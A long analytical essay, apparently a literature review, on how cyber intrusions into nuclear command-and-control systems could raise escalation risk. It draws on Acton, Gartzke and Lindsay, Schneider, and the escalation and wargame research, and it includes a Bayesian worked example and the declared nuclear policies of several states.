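### Faults that look like attacks

A government can reach the same conclusions when nobody has broken in. Acton calls this a false positive and describes two ways it could arise.

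If a communications link in a nuclear system fails during a crisis because of an old component or bad design, officials who already fear hackers will be inclined to suspect them. Operators may suspect them too, particularly if their superiors would otherwise blame them for the failure. Gartzke and Lindsay cite a declassified history according to which faulty components, loose circuits and a training tape in 1979 produced false launch indications at NORAD. The staff at the time could look for a fault, but staff today would also have to consider an intruder skilled enough to make the damage look like one.

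A state can also come to fear a cyberattack without any malfunction. A sophisticated attack might leave no trace until a leader orders a launch and the order fails to arrive. A state that believes its rival is capable of this could rationally conclude that it might be under attack even when every system seems to be working. Sensors have also given false warnings of missile attacks, and the minutes after such a warning are dangerous, but everyone knows it was a mistake once no missiles arrive. Fear of a hidden cyberattack can last much longer because there is no set time after which it is shown to be mistaken.

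Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a state could plant false signs of a break-in to make an opponent believe that its own nuclear forces are weaker than they are.

Fear of intrusion can also do harm in peacetime. Some nuclear weapons have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent their use without a code. A government worried that hackers could jam the locks might remove them, which would make it easier for its own officers to use a weapon without permission. Fear of hackers could also encourage a government to authorize nuclear use in advance, known as predelegation, by the relatively large number of fairly junior officers who can act without electronic communications.

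### Intrusions that nobody finds

So far the victim has been too frightened. Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about a victim that is not frightened enough.

Nuclear weapons are unusual in that a state can show them off without making them much weaker. An enemy that knows a lot about a missile still can't reliably stop it, and a single one might destroy a capital city. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph their missile and submarine bases. Because each superpower could see roughly what the other had, they could agree on how terrible a war would be without fighting one.

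A cyber operation loses its value when the other side learns of it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A government that threatened to use its access to a rival's command system would have to give enough detail to be believed, and the rival could use that detail to fix the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

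In a nuclear crisis, governments compete by raising the risk of war until one of them backs down. If one side has secretly gained the ability to delay the other's launch orders, it sees less reason to back down, but it cannot reveal its advantage without losing it. The other side still trusts its weakened deterrent and takes risks it would avoid if it knew the truth, so neither side gives way. An ally that relies on the weakened state for nuclear protection may make the crisis worse by behaving provocatively, because it doesn't know that the protection is unreliable.

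The two researchers describe what they would expect in a nuclear crisis, depending on whether an intruder has actually compromised the target's command system and what the target has detected.

| | No real compromise | Real compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war, because each side misjudges the other |
| Target detects something and cannot fix it | Rival can bluff, or target feels pressure to use its weapons | Rival can extract concessions, or target feels pressure to use its weapons |
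| Target detects something and fixes it | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

A false alarm or a rival's deception can lead a target to believe it has found a compromise when none exists, which is why the column for no real compromise has three rows.

The middle row is closest to Acton's concerns, though Gartzke and Lindsay are less sure than he is that discovery leads to escalation. A government that learns it is weaker than it thought might decide to compromise, but it could just as easily panic. It could also go back on any concessions once it had repaired the system. Repair creates a further problem, because the government has now learned something about its rival's intentions.

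The argument about hidden intrusions depends on demanding conditions, since the intrusion has to work substantially or completely, stay hidden, and give the attacker's leaders enough confidence to change how they bargain. An attacker that cannot test its code against the real system has reason to doubt that it will work when needed. Acton expects even a good operation to cause no more than a delay. Lindsay, who helped make the argument, later wrote in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that the difficulties of gaining remote access to a nuclear command system, and covert control over it, "cannot be overstated". Schneider raises the possibility that uncertainty about what cyber operations can do is itself stabilising.

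Misreading a discovered intrusion requires much less, because the victim only has to find the code and be afraid, whether or not it could ever have stopped a launch. This makes it the more likely of the two dangers between states with competent defenders, such as the United States and China. The danger from a hidden intrusion is more likely between unequal states, and Gartzke and Lindsay give the United States and North Korea as their example. The stronger side has the skill to get in and a strong temptation to use it, because it might hope to destroy a small arsenal almost entirely. The weaker side is unlikely to notice. Gartzke and Lindsay still regard the overall danger as very small, and argue that intrusion into nuclear command makes it slightly larger.

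### Is an attack coming?

A state can misread an intrusion even when it does not fear for its own weapons. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning", and the United States is his main example. Suppose that, during a conventional war with Russia, American officials come to believe, perhaps wrongly for any of the reasons above, that hackers are attacking their early-warning system. American missile defences depend on data from that system, so the officials might conclude that Moscow was trying to weaken the defences before a nuclear attack. Washington might then make nuclear threats or, in the worst case, use nuclear weapons first.

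Entanglement already creates a danger of misread intent for warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Hacking extends that danger to systems that serve only nuclear forces, because stray code or a third party's implant could turn up there too.

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the latest full public statement of American nuclear policy, states that the United States does not rely on launching while under attack, because its forces can withstand a first strike. The department expects leaders to have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. If that is right, a misread intrusion would be more likely to lead to threats and higher alert levels than to a launch. But the review concedes that new capabilities, including cyber ones, are likely to create "complex and unpredictable pathways for conflict escalation", especially where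 governments have little shared experience.

### How much a discovery should change the estimate

Officials who have found an intruder are trying to estimate the probability that an attack is coming. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to see how much one discovery ought to move that estimate. Let A stand for "the rival is preparing a disarming attack" and F for "we have found an intrusion in our nuclear networks". The rule is

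P(A given F) = P(F given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(F given A) × P(A) + P(F given not A) × P(not A)]

P(A) is the prior, the probability that officials gave to an attack before the discovery. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the defenders would find an intrusion with probability 0.9 if the rival were preparing a disarming attack. If it were not, they would still find one with probability 0.3, because rivals spy on each other all the time.

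In a calm period, officials might put the chance of an attack at 0.1%. Discovering an intrusion would raise that estimate to about 0.3%, which is 0.9 × 0.001 divided by the sum of 0.9 × 0.001 and 0.3 × 0.999.

In a crisis, defenders might put the chance that a rival is preparing an attack at 5% before they find any intrusion. In 1,000 such crises, the rival would be preparing an attack in 50, and the defenders would find an intrusion in 45 of those. They would also find one in 285 of the 950 crises in which the rival is preparing no attack. The rival would therefore be preparing an attack in 45 of the 330 crises in which the defenders find an intrusion, or about 14%.

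The officials find the same code in both cases, and it is equally strong evidence, roughly tripling a small probability of attack. Yet they end up thinking an attack is more than forty times as likely in the crisis as in the calm period, because they already thought it was more likely before they found the code. This may be why decades of tolerated spying are poor evidence of how a government would react during a confrontation. Even in the crisis, though, the odds are about six to one that no attack is coming.

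Nobody knows the real values of the example's 0.9 and 0.3, and the first may well be too high, because a state planning to disarm its rival would use its best tools and take the most trouble to hide them. If that lowered the chance of discovery to 0.2, below the 0.3 for ordinary spying, then finding an intruder should slightly reassure the victim, lowering a 5% prior to about 3%.

The 0.3 figure would also rise in a crisis, because both sides spy more. If the chance of finding an ordinary intrusion doubled to 0.6, the same discovery would raise officials' estimate from 5% to only about 7%. Leaders who raise their prior because of the crisis but still judge intrusions by peacetime standards will be more alarmed than they should be. A general rise in intrusions, which automation may cause, changes the calculation in a similar way.

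An implant left by a third party, such as China, is no evidence about whether Russia is planning an attack, because China's hackers would have left it either way. The simple formula applies only if officials know whose code they have found.

Officials may also count the same evidence twice. If technicians find a second implant and officials repeat the calculation, the estimate rises from 14% to 32%. That would be correct if the two discoveries were independent, but the second adds very little if both implants came from one spying campaign.

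With the original numbers, a search that finds no intruder should cut a 5% fear to less than 1%. But a government that believes its rival's hackers are undetectable will not be reassured, which is another form of Acton's false positive.

Finally, governments may respond differently to the same probability of attack. At 14%, a government with submarines at sea can wait, because it could still retaliate if the attack came, but one that expects to lose everything in the first hour may feel that it can't.

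### What governments have said they would do

Several nuclear-armed states have publicly linked attacks on their command systems to nuclear use, in words of varying clarity.

The most explicit US statement on a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks is the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018). Earlier policy had limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances", and the review added that these could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, such as attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, called the change from the 2010 wording unprecedented. *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018) reports that the Pentagon's policy chief, John Rood, declined at the press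 briefing to discuss when a non-nuclear attack such as a massive cyberattack would lead to nuclear use.

The Biden administration dropped the list in 2022. The Department of Defense referred instead to "a narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might still deter non-nuclear attacks with strategic effect. Acton, relying on the 2018 text, stated that American policy explicitly keeps open a nuclear response to attacks on nuclear command. The wording in force is no longer explicit on this point, but the option remains. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* points out that the category of strategic attacks still covers non-nuclear ones. The administration also considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but decided against it, citing the damage that rivals' non-nuclear weapons could do.

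The second Trump administration has not replaced this text. Its Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). In August 2026 the officials in charge said the review would not change declared policy on nuclear use, according to the Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

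Russia's language is broader. Its 2020 principles on nuclear deterrence, described in Arms Control Association's *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, listed an attack on critical government or military sites among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use, if disrupting those sites would undermine Russia's nuclear response. President Putin approved a revised version in November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) now refers to "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure". As before, the condition applies if disabling the infrastructure would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces.

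The change from "attack" to "actions affecting" may be partly due to translation. Read literally, the current English wording covers any action that affects infrastructure whose loss would matter, even if the action disables nothing. A spy's implant in a command network arguably qualifies, but Moscow has never said whether it does. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (Kacprzyk, 2024) finds that the main change is instead a lower declared threshold for nuclear use in response to a conventional attack.

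The Russian principles do not mention cyber operations, even in a long list of military risks that runs from missile defence to directed-energy weapons. Another of the conditions for nuclear use is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia, so code that could falsify warning data would be relevant to that condition too. Russian specialists disagree about the danger. Three quoted by Acton, including a former general in the missile forces, judged the command system too isolated and well protected to be vulnerable to hackers, although they thought the radio links to early-warning satellites were weaker. At about the same time, another influential scholar, Sergey Rogov, called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces.

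North Korea's 2022 law goes further than either. Besides the threat of pre-emption that Schneider cites, it provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if a hostile attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. If North Korean officers followed the law as written, they would have no chance to ask whether the code they had found was only there to spy, or who had planted it. The provision may be partly a bluff. Its obvious purpose is to deter attempts to kill or isolate Kim Jong Un, and the threat of an automatic strike serves that purpose well.

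China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. Under that pledge, it would not answer any cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Still, the Chinese scholars Tong Zhao and Li Bin, whom Acton quotes, found among their colleagues "an acute awareness" that the country's nuclear command system might be vulnerable, particularly to hackers. If China's government feared for its deterrent, it could move its mobile launchers out of their bases or raise their alert level, and American officials would then have to interpret those steps.

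The American and Russian positions are both deliberately vague. The Department of Defense stated in 2018 that it would keep some ambiguity about what might lead to a nuclear response, and the Russian Foreign Ministry lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among the principles of deterrence. This vagueness may make governments that use hackers more careful. It also means that an agency planning to enter a foreign military network cannot look up the threshold for a nuclear response, and that officials who find the intruder have no agreed rule for deciding whether anyone has crossed it.

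## Which parts of a nuclear command system make an intrusion most dangerous

Officials who discover an intruder will also want to know which part of the system the intruder has reached. A country can lose one radar out of a dozen with little effect, but losing the centre that interprets data from all twelve could leave it unable to detect an attack. Schneider argues that writers on cyber operations and nuclear war have mostly overlooked such differences. A network's layout strongly affects how much damage hackers could do, and therefore whether an intrusion is more likely to lead to deliberate, inadvertent or accidental nuclear use.

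### Nodes, hubs and paths

A node is anything in a network that sends, receives or processes information, such as a satellite, a command post or a bomber. A hub is a node with links to many others. A path is a route a message can take from one node to another. If forty radars report to one warning centre, the centre is a hub. If no other path leads from the radars to the president, an attacker can cut the president off from all forty by disabling the centre.

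Extra paths help because an attacker has to block every one of them. If an attack on any single path had a hypothetical 20% chance of working, and four paths each needed a separate attack, the chance of blocking all four would be 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. But if all four ran the same software, and a single flaw in it could disable them all, the chance would rise to about 20%. The number of paths is therefore a poor guide to safety unless the paths also differ.

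A dense network of small nodes, like the internet, can keep working after losing a great many of them. Governments still have good reasons to build nuclear networks around a few hubs, which are efficient and make it easier to keep secrets and control who can give an order. Schneider thinks a network could in principle be resilient, efficient and tightly controlled all at once, but it would be complicated and often expensive.

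### Four kinds of network

Schneider sorts networks by whether they rely on a few large hubs or many small nodes, and by whether they are separate from conventional forces or entangled with them, meaning that nuclear and conventional missions share the same equipment.

| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |
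| Entangled with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |

The table only ranks the four designs against each other. Nuclear use could be very unlikely in all of them.

Deliberate use depends on how certain the attacker is. An attacker who enters a separate network with few hubs knows that the target is nuclear and can be fairly confident that breaking one hub will cripple the rest. A government with that confidence might plan a first strike around the intrusion. Schneider also discusses the danger that the victim might strike first if it learned how exposed it was, but the table is based mainly on the attacker's reasoning.

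In entangled designs, where conventional and nuclear forces share a network, the danger comes from uncertainty. If the network relies on a few large hubs, those hubs are tempting targets in a conventional war, as in Posen's scenario. If it consists of many small nodes, an attacker has little reason to target any one of them. But the system may then be so complicated that neither the attacker nor the network's operators can predict what a small intrusion will do, which makes accidents more likely.

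### Sensors and processing centres

The few single-purpose satellites that gave the United States missile warning in the Cold War belonged in the table's top left cell. Schneider thinks today's many shared sensors are harder to disable, because an attacker would need a separate way into each type of sensor, and because software that compares many sources can often spot and discard a false reading from one of them.

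All these sensors send their data to a few processing centres, and armed forces are gathering the data into shared databases for machine-learning systems to analyse. The change that made the sensors hardier has made the centres more important. The centres are large hubs entangled with conventional operations, so they belong in the cell with the highest chance of inadvertent use. Schneider expects most attempts to shut a centre down to have only a brief effect, because such facilities have backups. A brief shutdown would mainly interest an attacker ready to strike at once.

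Whether sensors are now plentiful depends on which ones are counted. According to Cortino and Murphy, the United States has six dedicated infrared warning satellites and plans to replace them with four new ones and two more over the polar region. Ground radars and other sensors add to these, but judging how well they could replace a lost satellite would require access to classified data.

### Weapons and the vehicles that carry them

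Weapons networks have become sparser since the Cold War. The United States and Russia cut their arsenals, and American delivery platforms, meaning the aircraft, submarines and missile launchers that carry nuclear weapons, became fewer, more sophisticated and more expensive. High costs also push governments to use the same aircraft for nuclear and conventional missions. Some states rely on fewer kinds of platform. Britain has relied on submarines alone since it retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998, though Schneider groups it with France as a country with only submarines and aircraft.

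A sparse network makes each loss matter more. Schneider thinks a government would be most tempted to strike first if its intrusion reached the weapons themselves through a component that many of them share, because it might then expect no effective retaliation. Such an intrusion would take many years to prepare. Using different components in different weapons makes it harder still, though Lindsay points out that duplicate systems are expensive and varied ones are difficult to integrate.

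Schneider worries more about accidents and inadvertent escalation here. Scarce platforms are attractive targets in a conventional war, and fear of losing them may lead a government to put them on alert. The crew of a nuclear-armed aircraft on alert might then see its systems behave abnormally and have very little time to decide whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

Evidence about the security of these weapons is indirect. Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, cites a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which found that Pentagon testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of weapons systems under development and largely escaped notice. The report covered American weapons programmes in general, so it shows how they tend to go wrong but not whether any nuclear weapon has the same problem.

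### Command and communications

A command node is a place from which someone with authority can order or direct the use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states deliberately keep these nodes few to prevent unauthorised launches. Orders also run only from the leader down to the crews, along few links. Network theorists would call this structure fragile, but Schneider thinks governments knowingly accept the fragility to keep political control.

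A node with few links also gives an intruder few ways in, and governments guard or encrypt those links. Schneider therefore considers command nodes the hardest part of the system to attack successfully. They are also the most dangerous part to lose. Other sensors can cover for one that fails, but surviving weapons cannot retaliate without an order. An attacker confident of silencing the command nodes would have the strongest incentive to strike first.

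The United States is less exposed than this description suggests. It has fixed, airborne and mobile ground command posts, and it sends messages by cable, radio and satellite, which fail in different ways. Still, one small fault can have a large effect where there are few communication paths. In 2010, according to Lin, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for an hour because of a badly installed circuit card, not an intrusion.

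### Why false data is worse than no data

Schneider calls three different operations "most dangerous." Two of them, tampering with many weapons at once and silencing the command nodes, would do the most harm if they worked, but both are extremely difficult. The third, corrupting the data that decision-makers rely on, is more probable, so Schneider ranks it first in the conclusion.

When a sensor or processing centre stops working, its operators know that something is wrong and can switch to a backup or ask another site. Operators who receive false data may carry on as if it were true, as the staff at Natanz did when Stuxnet sent them reassuring readings. If they discover the deception, they have to wonder what else is false, and may disbelieve a genuine warning or all-clear. Schneider expects this distrust to spread easily in the large processing centres, where algorithms combine data in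 ways that operators do not fully understand. Even a small manipulation could lead them to doubt all of the system's output.

False data has entered American warning systems before without any hacking. Hays describes how the training-tape error of 1979 and a computer chip failure in 1980 both generated false warnings of a Soviet attack and led the United States to raise the alert status of its nuclear forces. Neither led to a launch. The Pentagon's guidance on seeking two independent sources followed these errors. It protects well against one faulty sensor, but would protect less well if the error arose in a single centre that processed both reports.

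In Schneider's account, fear of hacking leads a government to put its forces on alert and give launch authority to people further down the chain of command. Even a minor corruption of data could then cause someone to use a weapon by mistake. Schneider calls this accidental use, though the label would not fit a president who ordered a launch because of a false warning.

Of 21 ways in which cyber operations could raise the risk of nuclear escalation, Lindsay considers the cyber commitment problem, in which an attacker has to hide its advantage, the most dangerous because it could give even clear-thinking leaders a reason to go to war. Most of the other ways depend on panic or error. Lindsay asks why leaders who had lost confidence in their information because systems were failing would not simply hold back. Schneider concedes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms,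 especially those caused by cyber vulnerabilities.

Schneider's ranking depends on which operations attackers could carry out, while Lindsay's depends on what leaders would do after one succeeded. Schneider has the better case on feasibility, but Lindsay's objection is serious, because doubt gives a leader a reason to wait as long as the country's weapons would survive the delay. False data is therefore most dangerous to a government that believes it can't wait.

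### Old wiring and new networks

The best-known official judgement of the existing American system came from General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 26 February 2019 (*To Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command*, 2019). In the version of the transcript that U.S. Strategic Command posted, he said that one great advantage of the system's age was that "the cyber threats are actually fairly minimal", and that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months. He added that he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well, because engineers had built it some 50 years earlier along many different pathways, and that it would need replacing in about a decade.

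His successor, Admiral Charles Richard, gave a similar assessment in April 2021. Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM Head Tells Hill He's 'Confident' In NC3 Cybersecurity* (2021) quotes him crediting the system's "relative isolation" and redundancy. But he also said his top priority was to move away from old ways of operating, because he did not know how to secure a pre-internet weapon against hackers. In 2025, the next commander listed cyber among five evolving threats that the command was addressing, in *Testimony of General Anthony J. Cotton*. That list describes what opponents can do and does not show how well the old network would withstand them.

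Commanders have a reason to sound confident, since deterrence suffers if they don't, but there is also a technical reason to believe them. Lin argues that the protection comes less from the age of the parts than from the way engineers connected them. Engineers put even new components into an old design of dedicated point-to-point wires, few of which lead outside, so a remote hacker has little to connect to.

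Modernisation changes that design. In 2014 Hyten's predecessor, Admiral Cecil Haney, told Congress that the command was moving from hardwired systems to a national network based on internet protocols. The Pentagon also wants to link the sensors and weapons of all its services in a single network, and Hyten said in 2020 that nuclear command would operate partly within it. In Schneider's terms, the United States is moving from separate systems to entangled ones. Hays argues that much of the new risk arises where old equipment connects to digital equipment.

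Lin is at least as worried about complexity as about the new connections. A system that does more needs more code, which can contain more flaws. Systems are also most vulnerable when they are new, whereas engineers have had decades to find and fix the faults in the old one. Lin recommends running the old and new systems in parallel for an extended period and comparing their output, despite the cost.

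Keeping the old network indefinitely isn't realistic, and Schneider's table suggests that its isolation has a drawback. A separate network with few hubs is hard to enter, but an attacker who got in would know exactly what the target was and could be fairly sure of the effect. The newer design would probably let in more intruders, but each would have less reason to expect a decisive result. Which design is safer depends on how much harder the old network is to enter, and no public source gives a figure for that.

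### What outsiders can check

Schneider's argument is a theory illustrated with examples. No cyber operation has ever led to nuclear use, so nobody can compare outcomes across the four cells, and the history of false alarms is too short to use instead.

The theory also borrows from research on random failures, whereas hackers choose their targets. Schneider's example of a resilient network is the internet, which survives the random loss of a huge number of nodes. But network scientists have found that the internet is much more fragile when someone deliberately removes its largest hubs. This strengthens Schneider's concern about hubs, but it also means that having many nodes protects a network against hackers less than the example implies.

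Real systems are also difficult to classify. American sensors, processing centres and command posts fall into different cells, and an intrusion may pass from one to another. Placing each component requires knowledge of links and backups that governments keep secret. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the United States is known to test its nuclear command system regularly, including with simulated missile launches twice a year, but the performance figures are classified.

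Insiders may not know the answer either. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Securing Command*, General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command until 2013, said the system had no significant vulnerability that concerned him, then added, "We don't know what we don't know." A Pentagon advisory board had just reported that nobody had assessed most nuclear systems against a sophisticated cyberattack. Congress has since required the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to judge at least once a year whether the system could keep operating through a cyberattack by Russia or China, under the U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system*.

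Schneider's examples are mostly American, so the framework is less useful to the United States when it is the one hacking. The danger of an American intrusion into Chinese or North Korean networks would depend on how those networks are laid out, which American planners may not understand until their hackers are already inside.

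## Why cyber operations have rarely escalated, and what wargames show

Nuclear crises are too rare to show how governments would react to a compromised command system. Ordinary hacking between hostile states is common, though, and political scientists have counted incidents for more than a decade. Most conclude that it seldom escalates, which is hard to reconcile with the fears of Acton and other nuclear specialists.

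### What the incident counts show

The best-known count of cyber operations between states is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness started. They chose pairs of states with a history of hostility and searched public sources for operations by one against the other. In the early data, reported in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), they found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 active rivalries.

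In the Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. Only 89 of them, about a third, drew any cyber retaliation within a year. In 54 of those cases the retaliation was minor, such as defacing a website or temporarily flooding a server with traffic. American counter-operations against Russian and Chinese hackers made up 25 of the other 35. States that retaliated tended to match the severity of the original operation and rarely exceeded it.

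Valeriano and Jensen think governments sometimes hack when they might otherwise have used force. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, denial-of-service attacks hit Turkish state-owned banks and government websites. The attacks were a nuisance, but much less dangerous than missile strikes on Turkish bases would have been.

Version 2.0 of the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID) covers 2000 to 2020. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports 433 incidents, while Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023) count 429 in *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)*. Espionage accounts for 61% of the incidents and simple disruption for 28%, and only about 11% did serious harm to the target's networks. The researchers score severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass death, and no incident scored above 6.

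The one-third retaliation rate covers only retaliation by hacking, so a victim that responded with sanctions or indictments counts as not having retaliated. *Avoiding Escalation in Cyberspace*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, has a smaller count that includes conventional responses, and it still found that 78% of operations drew no counterstrike of any kind. Seventeen drew a cyber response, which was more severe than the original operation in only two cases, and seven drew a conventional response. These counts also include only operations that became public, and Valeriano and Jensen assume that countless others never did.

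Severity is also an imperfect measure of escalation because it tracks harm done. A dormant implant in a missile-warning network would do no harm but would still alarm the government that found it. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers rarely measure escalation by transparent, reproducible rules and often use incident counts or severity instead.

### Hacking in wartime

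Most of the counted incidents happened in peacetime, which may be too easy a test. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) compared the timing of cyber activity with the timing of the fighting in Ukraine, one of the first wars in which both sides hacked extensively. It found that cyber activity had no discernible effect on how either side fought, and that the hackers had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. In Syria, too, the timing of cyber actions was independent of the fighting.

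The Carnegie Endowment judged that disruptive Russian cyber operations may have contributed modestly to the opening assault of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 but did negligible damage afterwards. Ordinary radio jamming was more clearly useful in the battle for Kyiv.

Both studies are about whether hacking helps armies, not whether it provokes their enemies. The two questions are connected, because an operation that leaves the other side fighting as before gives it little reason to do anything drastic. But this reasoning does not extend to nuclear command, where an intrusion could alarm a government without affecting the battlefield.

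### Asking people how they would respond

In survey experiments, Schneider and Sarah Kreps described attacks on the United States to Americans, varying the means of attack, and asked how the country should respond. People were less willing to use force in response to a cyberattack than to a conventional attack that did similar damage. The researchers concluded that hacking may not stir the emotions that more visible violence does. If so, there is a kind of firebreak between hacking and bombing, which people hesitate to cross even when both do the same damage.

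Jensen and Valeriano used simulations as well as surveys in *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019) and reached a stronger conclusion. They argue that hacking gives leaders in a crisis an "off-ramp", a way to respond without using military force. Their later chapter, *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, describes it as a move that improves a state's bargaining position without giving up a significant strategic advantage.

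Answering a questionnaire is very different from making a decision in a crisis. Respondents also don't always understand the scenario. When Schneider and two other researchers gave the same crisis scenario to survey respondents and to players in an online wargame, 97.5% of the players answered comprehension questions correctly, compared with 73% of the respondents. Public opinion may also matter little in a nuclear crisis that lasts hours and that the public may not know about.

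### Why hacking is a poor way to escalate

Borghard and Lonergan (2019) give a four-part argument in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that cyber operations have rarely escalated because of the technical nature of hacking.

A government that wants to escalate by hacking may have no attack ready to use. Attacks on valuable targets take a long time to prepare, must be tailored to particular machines, and can fail as soon as the defender installs an update. Even WannaCry, which struck hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, worked almost exclusively on one version of Windows. General Nakasone said in 2019 that American cyber capabilities "rarely last 6 months". So after one or two exchanges, both sides would probably have to stop and rebuild their capabilities, which would give leaders time to talk.

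Even when the tools exist, their effects are usually limited. Borghard and Lonergan compare a successful attack on a power grid with Hurricane Sandy, which cut power to more than 8.5 million people in the United States in 2012. About 50 people died because of the long outages. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid affected 225,000 customers for several hours and killed nobody. The NotPetya malware cost companies an estimated $10 billion in 2017, yet no government treated it as an act of war.

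Cyber weapons also have what Borghard and Lonergan call a "use it and lose it" quality, because an attack gives away access that may have been a valuable source of intelligence for the attacker.

Finally, a victim is unlikely to respond with military force, because hacking has not caused the kind of bloodshed that leads the public to demand it. By 2019 the two researchers knew of only two cases in which a state had used force in response to hacking. The United States used drones against Islamic State hackers in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas's hackers in 2019. Neither group could do much to escalate in return.

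Borghard and Lonergan think escalation is possible, and that the main danger arises when the stakes are high and one side wants to escalate. If that government finds it has no cyber option, it might use missiles instead. They also consider the objection that states can gain access to systems years ahead, as American agencies say Volt Typhoon did. They reply that defenders may find this access before the crisis, and that keeping it through several rounds of attack and repair would still be hard.

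This explains ordinary hacking well, but parts of it work differently for nuclear command. Casualty counts are a poor measure of the value of delaying an enemy's launch order, which would depend on what happened during the delay. The short life of an exploit makes a government reluctant to use one up in a minor dispute, but in a war that might go nuclear it could be a reason to use the exploit while it still works. Borghard and Lonergan accept that this temptation may exist when stakes are high.

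The two later turned the argument into a book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, with Borghard now publishing as Erica Lonergan. According to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *Book Talk* (2023), its main claim is that cyberspace is less dangerous than conventional wisdom suggests. But the Lonergans find escalation more plausible when a government believes that hacking threatens its ability to fight, and they include nuclear forces in this exception. So two of the leading sceptics about cyber escalation do not extend their scepticism to an intrusion into a nuclear command system.

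### A wargame with 580 players

With no real cases of such intrusions to study, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) simulated them in a wargame for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Between 2018 and 2020, they ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams. They held sessions at the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories (which works on nuclear weapons), MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, including one online. About 71% of the players were American. More than half were senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience, though only 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts.

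Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented country, Our State, with roles such as head of state and defence minister. Nobody played its neighbour, Other State, which was its equal in almost everything. Both had advanced economies, strong armed forces and nuclear weapons that they could deliver from land, sea and air. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, sends in security forces and threatens to defend its gains by any means, "including the nuclear option". In the second, it invades Our State itself and mobilises its nuclear forces, and players learn that it is considering using nuclear weapons first. Teams chose from a list of sixteen actions, ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack, and wrote a plan explaining their choices. Players then filled in individual surveys.

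The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both, or neither. An exploit was a way to hack Other State's nuclear command system and cut off its ability to launch. A vulnerability meant that intelligence reported Other State could do the same to the team. The two were described in nearly identical words. The attack had a high probability of success and would last for an unknown time, and nobody could say how long the opening would exist or how to close it. The researchers acknowledge that real attacks are unlikely to be this effective. They chose an extreme case so that, if hacking made no difference there, they could be fairly sure it would not matter elsewhere.

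The design tested three rival ideas. If fear of being disarmed pushes governments to use nuclear weapons early, the vulnerable teams should have been the most likely to do so. If uncertainty makes people cautious, the vulnerable teams should have held back. If confidence drives escalation, the teams with an exploit should have been the most likely to escalate.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Hacked the rival's nuclear command, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
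|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30%, counted together with the teams that had neither | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30%, counted together with the vulnerability-only teams | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had an exploit. Almost 90% of teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert in that scenario, while teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

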